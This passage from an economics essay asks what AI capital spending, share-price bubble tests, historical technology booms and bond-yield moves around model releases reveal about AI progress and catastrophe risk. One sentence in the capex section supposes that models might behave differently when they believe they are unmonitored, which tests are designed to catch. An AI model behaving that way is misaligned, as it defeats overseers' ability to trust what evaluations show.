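The paper supports the 50% by citing how much forecasts of advanced AI differ. In March 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about 2028, while a survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. These forecasts are themselves AI timelines, so a forecaster who shortened their own timelines because of the two larger scenarios would be treating other people's timelines as evidence from investment.

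For the years after 2030, the paper uses a 4% annual chance of a boom, which it derives from share prices. Companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices in May 2026. If investors require about 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% chance of a 2.7-fold boom produces roughly that growth. This is the paper's weakest step, because it treats the expected dividend growth of the whole index, including banks and drug makers, as the growth rate of the AI sector.

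Some AI executives who don't run any of the five companies predict far more growth than those companies' spending implies. Wachter and Wachter interpret the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take three further booms. Elon Musk expects the economy to double in five or six years, which is also more growth than in the singularity scenario.

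### How racing inflates the estimate

Managers may all be making the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending shows only the boom that managers expect, and they mention the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Five companies that read the same research, hire from the same laboratories and watch each other's announcements do not make independent forecasts.

Competition can also push spending up even when companies aren't mistaken about the technology. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition in research can produce more innovation than is best for society. They also found that a monopolist may gain by investing early to keep rivals out. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that total research can be excessive even if each firm does too little, because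 too many firms enter.

A textbook contest model shows how competition makes it harder to infer companies' expectations from their spending. Suppose a market worth $1 trillion goes to a single winner, and each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending. With n equal companies and a prize V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Two companies spend $250 billion each, for a total of $500 billion. Five companies spend $160 billion each, for a total of $800 billion, and each still expects a profit of $40 billion on average. An outsider who saw only the 60% increase in total spending would conclude that expectations had risen, although nobody has changed their mind about what AI is worth.

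*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the current boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market. It finds that companies invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. If this is right, part of the recent growth in capital spending reflects strong competition between companies and gives forecasters no new evidence about AI's productivity.

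Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. The factors differ partly because the companies started from different levels of capex in 2022. Warehouses inflate Amazon's figure for that year, while Oracle spent only $5 billion.

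These results do not answer the objection. Suppose five equal companies share a market that is not growing, and each expects to end up with half of it, though at most two can. Each builds 2.5 times its present capacity, so the formula gives a factor of 2.5 for every company and for the group. But the companies all expect to grow by taking each other's customers, and none of them expects AI to become more productive.

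Some AI spending protects a company's existing business. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which investing heavily is each company's best choice whatever the others do, because falling behind could destroy the company while overbuilding only costs money. The investment firm Sequoia Capital similarly argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that AI is both a threat and an opportunity for the big cloud companies, so they can't risk waiting. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said in September that some AI spending could be "table stakes" (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

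*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes that yearly AI revenue should cover running costs, the cost of capital, and capital spending divided by the equipment's useful life. Spending to protect an existing business can fail this test and still make sense. Suppose $200 billion of data centres will bring in new revenue worth $150 billion after running costs and remove a 5% chance of losing an existing business worth $2 trillion. The protection is worth $100 billion, so the company should build. Anyone who assumed that the new revenue had to cover the whole cost would overestimate by a third what managers expect that revenue to be worth.

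Other factors bias the estimate downwards. A company with monopoly power may build less to keep prices high, and cautious managers may hold back from such a large bet. In either case, they would expect more productivity than their spending implies. The five-company total also leaves out xAI and the neoclouds. Shortages of chips and electricity can keep capex below what managers want, which is probably the most important downward bias at the moment. CNA's *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven earnings beat* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed a higher spending plan in July partly to faster delivery of capacity. This suggests that supply, rather than deliberate restraint, had been limiting Alphabet's spending.

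Nobody has measured how far these biases cancel out. The factor of 2.7 is best treated as a rough sign that managers expect AI to become much more productive, though racing could well explain part of it.

### The much lower estimate from tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.7% over ten years. In round numbers, he multiplied three figures: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (20%), the share of those that companies would find it profitable to use AI for within ten years (23%), and the amount AI would cut the cost of those tasks (15%). This gives 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%.

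The 5.4% in the moderate scenario is not directly comparable to Acemoglu's figure because it includes the output of the additional data centres. Without that output, Wachter and Wachter's lowest figure is still four or five times Acemoglu's.

The main disagreement is over which tasks to count. Acemoglu took his cost savings from early experiments with language models and did not assume that AI would learn entirely new kinds of work. Managers who order a data centre for 2028 are paying for models that do not exist yet. If AI had stopped improving in 2024, Acemoglu's method would probably give the better forecast. But AI can now also draft an economics paper from an outline, as Chen's agents did, so Acemoglu's figures of 20% and 15% look too low. His point that companies adopt profitable technology slowly is still correct.

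Official statistics do not settle whether AI is raising productivity. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, finds that slower growth in labour inputs accounts for the whole measured pickup in US productivity, leaving technology's contribution slightly negative. But economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) note that heavy investment typically comes before measurable gains for technologies like AI. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario adds an average of 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030. In their model, much of the gain comes as soon as productivity jumps, and the rest comes by the end of 2027, when the companies have finished expanding their capital. Weak figures now are therefore some evidence against the scenario, and the same figures in 2029 would be much stronger evidence. If the gains never come, Wachter and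 Wachter write, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

### When managers and investors disagree

Analysts raised their forecast of 2027 capex most for Alphabet, from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to the Barron's analysis in Mint. The increase was 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft, the largest revision in at least a decade for each of them. A forecaster who had relied on the early estimates should have learned a lot from the companies' announcements, and much more than one who had extended the growth of 2024 and 2025.

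On 22 July 2026 Alphabet raised its capex plan for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, while analysts had expected about $186 billion. Its shares fell 7% the next day, even though cloud revenue had grown 82%, compared with the 64% that analysts expected. CNA reports that the shares were mostly flat in after-hours trading until Alphabet announced the new plan, which suggests that the plan set off at least the start of the fall.

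Alphabet lost about $275 billion of market value that day, according to International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026). The loss was about 18 times the $15 billion increase in planned spending, so investors cannot have been worried only about wasting the extra money. They may also have expected higher spending in later years, or less profit from Alphabet's spending as a whole. Alphabet had also just reported the first negative free cash flow in its history and had delayed its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

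Investors do not always punish higher spending. In April, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans on the same evening, Alphabet by $5 billion and Meta by $10 billion. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% in late trading while Meta's fell more than 6%. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to cloud computing. Alphabet rents out its data centres and reported a 63% rise in cloud revenue, while Meta had no such business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that the company had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. Meta's larger increase may explain part of the difference, but investors probably reacted mostly to how much of AI's value each company seemed likely to keep.

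Managers have information that investors lack. They see orders before the revenue arrives, and they can test models months before release. In July, Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and had started training Gemini 4. Some of what managers know becomes public later. Alphabet's backlog of signed cloud contracts grew from roughly $460 billion to $514 billion in the second quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Parent Alphabet Hikes Spending Outlook* (2026). The company expected more than half of the backlog to become revenue within two years. But that will happen only if customers can pay, and AI developers such as Anthropic are among Google's large customers.

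Alphabet's managers know their own order book, but investors can add up five companies' plans and ask whether the market has room for all of them. Investors also have less reason to favour expansion. A chief executive who builds too little may lose his job and the company's position in AI, while shareholders bear most of the cost of building too much. Geo News' *Google shares slide as Alphabet's rising AI costs unsettle investors* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the spending in October as long-range planning, while Angelo Kourkafas of the brokerage Edward Jones said shareholders wanted clear evidence of future profits.

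Alphabet's managers may be right that demand for AI will fill every data centre they build, even if its investors may also be right that competition will keep profits low. The managers' view of demand matters more for AI timelines, but forecasters have to allow for the managers' incentive to build.

### From productivity to catastrophe

If the managers are right, productivity in the AI sector will rise 2.7-fold. This could happen because cheaper computing lets companies sell models like today's to many more customers, or because AI agents take over most AI research. Either outcome would justify the same data centres, but the second would be far more worrying to people concerned about loss of control. Capital spending totals do not show which outcome companies are preparing for, because the same chips can train new models, serve customers or run safety tests.

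Capex figures also don't show whether developers can control the systems they build. In the earlier worked example, high capex raised the estimated chance of catastrophe only from 17% to 18.3%, by making a stall in AI progress less likely. Estimating the chance of catastrophe in each case (5% with a stall, 20% without) requires other evidence, such as whether models follow instructions in tests designed to look unmonitored.

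Heavy spending does not show that managers think AI is safe. Suppose a $100 billion project will return $150 billion if all goes well and nothing if AI causes human extinction. A company that considers only its owners' money should go ahead if it thinks the chance of extinction is below one third. If its managers think rivals will build the same systems anyway, the risk does not affect the decision, because the $100 billion saved by not investing would also be worthless after extinction.

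## Statistical tests for a bubble and earlier technology booms

Economists cannot directly observe what investors expect, so many look for bubbles in how prices move. A bubble should make prices rise at an increasing rate. The earlier share with a $4 dividend is worth $100 at 4% growth and a required return of 8%. If it sells for $150, the extra $50 earns no dividend, so buyers will pay it only if they expect it to grow by 8% a year. The share price therefore rises by 5.3% in the first year, then faster as the bubble becomes a larger part of it. Buyers will probably demand even faster growth to compensate for the risk that the bubble bursts.

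### How a test for explosive prices works

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, turned this idea into a test. It uses a regression of the price on its own past, which Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, write as:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + φ₁Δxₜ₋₁ + … + φ_LΔxₜ₋L + uₜ

Here xₜ is the price at time t, often in logarithms, μ is a constant and uₜ is a random shock. The φ terms allow for short-lived momentum. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to a normal level. If δ equals 1, the price follows a random walk, in which the next change does not depend on how high the price is.

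Prices are explosive if δ is above 1. Each period's rise is then δ times the previous one, leaving aside shocks and momentum. With monthly data in logarithms and δ = 1.05, a share rising by 1% a month will be rising by about 3% a month two years later, whereas with constant growth it would still be rising by 1%.

Prices are so noisy that an estimate of δ slightly above 1 proves little. Researchers therefore simulate many random walks and set a threshold that only 5% or 10% of them exceed by chance.

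An explosive period may last only a few months, so a single regression over thirty years could miss it. Phillips and colleagues therefore start with a short window of data and repeat the test each time they add an observation. They date the start of a bubble to when the test statistic rises above the threshold, and its end to when it drops back below. A later version, called PSY after Phillips, Shi and Yu, also varies the window's start date, so it can find several bubbles in one series.

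Even for the dot-com bubble, the statistical evidence is weak and the dates are uncertain. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the PSY test on monthly Nasdaq data from 1975 to 2005, using a minimum window of about 38 months, which allows some 56,000 regressions. The statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% threshold of 2.175 and well below the 1% threshold of 2.660. The test detected explosive prices only in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000, whereas Phillips and colleagues had dated the start of the bubble to mid-1995.

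### Which AI shares test positive

Sarkar and Wells tested twelve companies' daily share prices from 2018 to 2026. Seven are the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). The others are the chip companies TSMC, Broadcom, ASML and Micron, and the software company Palantir.

The standard test assumes that random shocks have the same typical size throughout, but AI shares are much more volatile in some months than in others. A few large gains in a volatile month can push the statistic over a threshold that researchers calculated for steady volatility. Sarkar and Wells consider the original method's finding of a bubble in Nvidia between June and November 2023 a false alarm of this kind.

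They therefore simulated random walks with changing volatility and set the threshold at log(n)/10, where n is the number of observations. With 1,000 days of data, this is about 0.69, compared with about 0.02 in the original method. They count a bubble only after the statistic has stayed above the threshold for two months. They use a separate threshold for the bubble's end, because prices that have already been explosive behave differently from a random walk.

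The original method finds bubbles in eleven of the twelve shares in 2022–2026. It also finds them in ten of the eleven shares it could test in 2018–2020, before ChatGPT existed, so a positive result means very little. The robust method finds bubbles in six shares in 2022–2026: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron.

Broadcom's episode was short, although its shares rose from about $47 in November 2022 to $325 in October 2025. Tesla's lasted from June 2020 to March 2021, before the AI boom. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and had not ended when the data did. The same method finds no episode in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026, but it does find one from April 1995 to September 2000.

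Nvidia's episode ran from November 2023 to September 2024 according to the paper's text, or from January to August 2024 according to its charts. It did not end in a crash, and Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, about eight times their price in January 2023. A "collapse" in this kind of test can simply mean that prices have stopped accelerating.

About one random walk in ten exceeds the threshold at any given date, so one of the six positive results could easily be a false alarm. Only Micron has a 95% confidence interval for δ that lies entirely above 1. The negative result for the Nasdaq is not strong evidence either, because when Sarkar and Wells simulated prices with a known bubble, the method failed to find the bubble's start in a sixth to a third of cases.

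### When the technology itself makes prices explosive

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) used the PSY test in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* and found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), describes the exuberance as concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

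A successful technology can also produce explosive prices without a bubble. Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the Federal Reserve economist) simulated a stock market in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. As the best years get closer, investors discount them less, and share prices accelerate. A test at the 5% significance level should give false alarms in 5% of such simulations. The PSY test gave false alarms in 93% of them when they applied it to prices, and in 100% when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

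To correct for this, they estimated how Nasdaq prices had moved with productivity, IT investment and patents between 1975 and 1990. They used that relationship to predict prices in the dot-com years and tested only the part of prices it didn't explain. They still found an explosive period from December 1999 to March 2000. After a similar adjustment, the AI rally of 2020–2025 showed no explosive period, although Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble when tested separately.

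The adjustment may remove part of a real bubble. High share prices make it easier to fund data centres, which count as IT investment and so raise the estimate of what the shares should be worth. If this feedback hid 60% of a bubble, the test would detect only the other 40%. Chen and colleagues therefore trust their positive result for the dot-com years more than their negative one for AI. The problem is probably serious in the current boom because companies have started to sell shares to pay for chips.

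| Study | Method | 1990s Nasdaq | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Original test | Bubble from mid-1995 | – |
| Sarkar and Wells | Allows for changing volatility | April 1995 to September 2000 | Six of twelve shares, but not the Nasdaq |
| Basele and colleagues | PSY | – | Nasdaq and six of the Magnificent Seven |
| Chen and colleagues | PSY after removing technology's estimated effect | December 1999 to March 2000 | None in the overall market |

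### Different verdicts for different parts of the industry

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes to combine price tests with other evidence, separately for chips, cloud computing, data centres, AI developers and applications. An analyst would first work out how much each company really depends on AI, then estimate its value F from several forecasts of its cash flow and calculate log P − log F, where P is the market price. A gap that keeps growing is a warning sign. The framework also uses the payback test for capital spending and measures of hype, such as news volume and new share issues.

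For prices, it adds a second method to the explosive-price tests. This method fits a curve in which the price rises ever more steeply towards a critical date, with swings that become more and more frequent:

log p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω log(t_c − t) − φ]

Here t_c is the critical date, when a crash is most likely; m controls the acceleration; and ω and φ control the swings. Researchers fit seven numbers to one price series, so small changes in the data can move the estimated critical date a lot. A newer version adds a hype index and a measure of sentiment.

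The paper runs none of these tests. It bases its verdict, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", on published evidence. Revenue such as Nvidia's $81.6 billion in a single quarter counts against a bubble, while high private valuations and spending that has grown faster than income count towards one. The paper describes privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects as the most bubble-like, and the big infrastructure companies as better supported.

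Sarkar and Wells find their clearest current bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, which are infrastructure companies with large revenues. Both papers may be right, because a profitable company can still be overpriced. Explosive-price tests need frequent market prices, so researchers cannot apply them to a developer whose valuation changes only when it raises money.

Both papers came out before the share-price falls of autumn 2026, which support their verdicts only weakly. Sarkar and Wells had reported a continuing bubble in Alphabet, and the company lost 13% of its value in one day in late October. Bad news about a correctly priced company could have caused the same drop. The falls might end the episodes that were still open in their data, but this would not show that the earlier prices were too high. The falls are even weaker evidence for the verdict of *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, since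 most of the companies it mainly suspects are not publicly traded. It also warns that a bubble can last for years, or deflate because earnings catch up with prices.

### Crashes without irrational investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that shares can rise and crash even if investors are rational and the technology succeeds. In their model, companies first try a new technology on a small scale, because nobody knows how productive it is. Failure would hurt only those companies, and investors can spread this risk across many shares, so they require little extra return for it.

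Good results for a new technology raise share prices, but they also make the whole economy more likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt every company at once. Investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying, so they require a higher return, and prices fall. Nobody in the model expects the fall, but it shows up in hindsight because historians study the technologies that the economy adopted. As the model predicts, the Nasdaq's volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002, and its sensitivity to the overall market doubled.

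This explanation has problems. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to almost certain, and risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising under all realistic settings. The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but dot-com profits fell along with share prices. The profits and share prices of AI companies rose together until at least December 2025.

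An older argument by Pástor and Veronesi, from 2006, is more convincing: uncertainty about growth can itself raise share prices. Suppose investors in the share with the $4 dividend think that growth of 2% and growth of 6% are equally likely. At a required return of 8%, the share is worth $67 in the first case and $200 in the second, so they pay the average, $133. They would pay only $100 if they were sure of 4%. If growth then turns out to be 2%, the price halves, although nobody made a mistake. Uncertainty about AI could raise share prices in the same way, and they would crash if the news was bad.

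### How often large price rises end in a crash

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) responds to Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. It examines what followed the 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares gained at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. It defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

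| Rise over two years | US industries that then crashed | Foreign sectors that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (base rate) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |

Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a 100% rise, the average industry earned roughly nothing, about the same as the market. The 19 industries that did not crash gained another 46%. Even those that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months later, so an investor who sold at the first warning would have missed large gains.

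The 40 cases are not independent, because four of them are parts of the dot-com bubble. The AI boom is also hard to place in the table. The Nasdaq's 130% rise since ChatGPT's release took almost four years, which is too long to qualify, although a narrower group of chip companies might.

Price rises that ended in a crash came with rising volatility, new share issues, a sudden acceleration and larger gains for young companies more often than other price rises did. The share sales that Alphabet and Meta announced in 2026 fit this pattern. Sales growth did not help predict which US industries would crash, so the fast-growing revenue of AI companies does not prove that their shares are safe.

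### Railways, the internet and optical fibre

Investors in the 1840s paid too much for shares in Britain's railways, even though the technology changed the country. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, and by 1850 they had fallen about two thirds from their peak. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but they completed more than 6,000 miles, over half the length of Britain's present network. Passenger journeys roughly doubled during the 1850s.

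The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The crash was even worse for companies that had made or laid optical fibre. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and Corning, which made the fibre, lost about 99% of its market value. By common estimates, less than 5% of the new American fibre was in use at the time. Cables later sold cheaply, and video streaming and cloud computing helped to fill them.

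The number of internet users worldwide grew by roughly half between 2000 and 2002, even as the shares crashed, and Pástor and Veronesi note that US productivity growth accelerated sharply after 2002. A forecaster who inferred from share prices in 2001 that the internet was a disappointment would have been proved wrong within a few years.

AI data centres would be less useful after a crash than railways or fibre. A railway line can last for more than a century and a cable for decades. Chips would keep less than a quarter of their original value after five idle years at the depreciation rate that Wachter and Wachter assume, though the buildings and power connections would last longer. A crash in AI shares could therefore leave behind less computing power than the amount spent suggests.

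### What a positive test supports

The railway and internet booms show that there can be a price bubble even when the technology's capabilities are not overstated. Tests for explosive prices provide only weak evidence of a bubble, and no evidence that AI's capabilities are overstated, because their main input is past prices.

A positive test justifies raising the estimated chance of a large fall in share prices, and therefore of a shortage of money for new data centres. The figures from Greenwood and colleagues indicate roughly how much to raise it, if the price rise is as large as those they studied.

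Suppose AI shares have doubled, so the probability of a crash within two years is 50% even if AI keeps improving, and 70% if progress stalls. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, instead of the 2 in the first worked example, and a crash lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe only from 17% to about 16%. A positive bubble test before the crash lowers the estimate only if explosive prices are more common when progress is about to stall, which none of these studies tested.

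## Interest rates and bond yields around AI model releases

Unlike a share, a US government bond pays fixed amounts, so its price depends mostly on how much investors value future money relative to money today. If investors expect AI to transform the economy, or to kill everyone, they should value future money differently, even if they own no AI shares.

A government bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until the government repays it. Yields rise when prices fall. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. Economists can read it almost directly from the yields of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

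### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in ten years. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

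To derive this, suppose a household gives up a little consumption this year to buy a safe bond with a real return of r. It keeps buying until the last dollar it gives up is worth exactly as much as what it expects to get back:

u′(C₀) = β(1 − δ)(1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next year, and u′(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption. E is the average over possible outcomes, β is a number slightly below 1 that captures impatience, and δ is the chance of extinction during the year. A common assumption is that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion. If γ is 2, people whose consumption doubles value an additional dollar a quarter as much as before. Taking logarithms then gives approximately

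r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

ρ is the rate of impatience, g is expected consumption growth, and σ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of uncertainty. The table changes one expectation at a time from a baseline of 1% impatience, 1% growth, a 2% standard deviation, risk aversion of 2 and no extinction risk.

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.9% |
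| Growth of 2% instead of 1% | 4.9% |
| A 1% annual chance of extinction | 3.9% |
| A standard deviation of 10% instead of 2% | 1.0% |

An extra percentage point of growth adds two percentage points to the interest rate, and a 1% annual chance of extinction adds one. Greater uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more for bad years. Chow and colleagues calculate that explosive growth of 30% a year would bring a real interest rate of 31%, even with risk aversion of only 1.

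They also checked whether growth and real rates move together in practice. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and used professional forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the June 2026 revision of the paper again finds a positive link across countries, while earlier studies, which often used short-term rates, found a weak or negative one. Short-term rates can mislead because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so for a few years high rates can cause low growth.

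Expecting faster growth from AI would not always raise interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI creates so many new products that additional money stays as useful as before. Chow and colleagues note that extinction risk would still raise interest rates in both cases.

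The argument first appeared in January 2023 as a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They inferred from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. But low rates are compatible with a modest chance of transformative AI. If investors saw a 10% chance that extinction or extreme abundance would make money worthless within 30 years, a 30-year bond would lose 10% of its price, and its yield would rise by −ln(0.9)/30, or only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points.

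Halperin's more recent statements are consistent with this. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that markets do not strongly expect growth of 30% a year in the coming decades. He added that even 5% growth would be astounding, but it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

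### Yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on much more than AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed when investors learned something about AI. Their event study compares yield changes around major model releases with yield changes at other times. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these developers because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

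Yields fell around the releases, although in the equation faster growth or greater danger should raise them. The average fall exceeded ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and yields were still lower about six weeks later. The decline began 10–15 trading days before the release, possibly because news leaked. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

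Andrews and Farboodi used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. The 30-day windows contain 30 × 61 = 1,830 days in total, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls in more than two windows. To deal with the overlap, they estimated the regression

Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ·1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Δyₜ is the change in a yield on day t, τ is each release date, and j counts the days before or after it. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t is j days from release τ, and 0 otherwise. εₜ is everything else that moved yields that day. Adding up the αⱼ over the window gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that all releases have the same effect and that overlapping effects add up.

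Two tests then estimate how easily chance could have produced such changes. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checks how often they give an equally extreme result. This test would be misleading if developers time their releases in response to each other, so the time-shift test keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Because the shifts require yield data from long after each release, Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

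Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of the release. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The researchers corrected these for testing many kinds of bonds at once.

| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
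|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast nearer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought the forecast nearer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved it further away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that moved it further away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Before the correction, the permutation test's p-value of 0.04 for ten-year Treasuries in the 30-day window also looked significant. Picking the better of the two windows also requires doubling its p-value, which raises 0.039 to 0.078.

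The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought the forecast nearer, where the permutation p-value is 0.014 even after doubling. Larger shifts in the forecast were also associated with larger changes in yields over 15 days, but not over 30.

The pattern held up in most of Andrews and Farboodi's other checks. They controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and compared the releases with dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and bond auctions. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1, might have affected the results, but dropping any single date made little difference. When certain sets of two or three dates were dropped, yields still fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

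### The opposite result for open-weight models

Almost all the models in this sample are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service, whereas anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and 2025, including models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

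The yield on 30-year US bonds fell by 13–18 basis points in the 15 trading days before and after a closed release, and rose by 11–15 basis points around an open-weight release. The difference between the two is highly significant, but the rise on its own is less certain, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

This makes it harder to believe that investors were responding to AI capability itself, because open and closed models use similar technology. Closed models tend to be more advanced, but Björkegren found no consistent difference in how yields moved around releases of better and worse models, or of models near the frontier and far behind it. Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models also had similar effects.

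Whether the Metaculus forecast moved nearer also made little difference in Björkegren's data, although Andrews and Farboodi's most significant results depend on that distinction. Opposite effects of open and closed models might have hidden a difference. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast nearer, but the result was less statistically significant.

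One explanation is that open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies then borrow more. Investors may also expect open models to spread the benefits more widely, or to be more dangerous. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations, and the result could also be a coincidence, since there were only about two dozen releases of each kind.

### What the falls could mean

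Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall around closed models, if it is real, with an economic model much like the equation above, in which one representative person stands for all investors. From TIPS, they calculate the real interest rates that investors expect for the period starting ten years ahead. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. Greater uncertainty should have lowered rates for distant years more than for nearer ones, but they found no sign of this.

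The remaining explanations are lower expected growth and a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The fall corresponds to either 0.049 percentage points less consumption growth a year (0.098/2, with risk aversion of 2) or a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. A mixture of the two would also fit.

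Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in growth or 2.93 percentage points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The drop in growth would eliminate most of the normal growth in American living standards. Since a probability cannot be negative, the other drop would mean that investors in November 2022 had to estimate the annual chance at 2.9% or more, which is at least about 26% per decade.

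Andrews and Farboodi can partly test the extreme-outcome explanation by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones (TIPS). Suppose an ordinary bond due in 2040 costs $50 and a TIPS bond due on the same day costs $75. If investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction before then, both prices fall 10%, to $45 and $67.50, and their ratio stays at 2 to 3. A change in the ratio therefore needs another explanation, such as a change in expected inflation.

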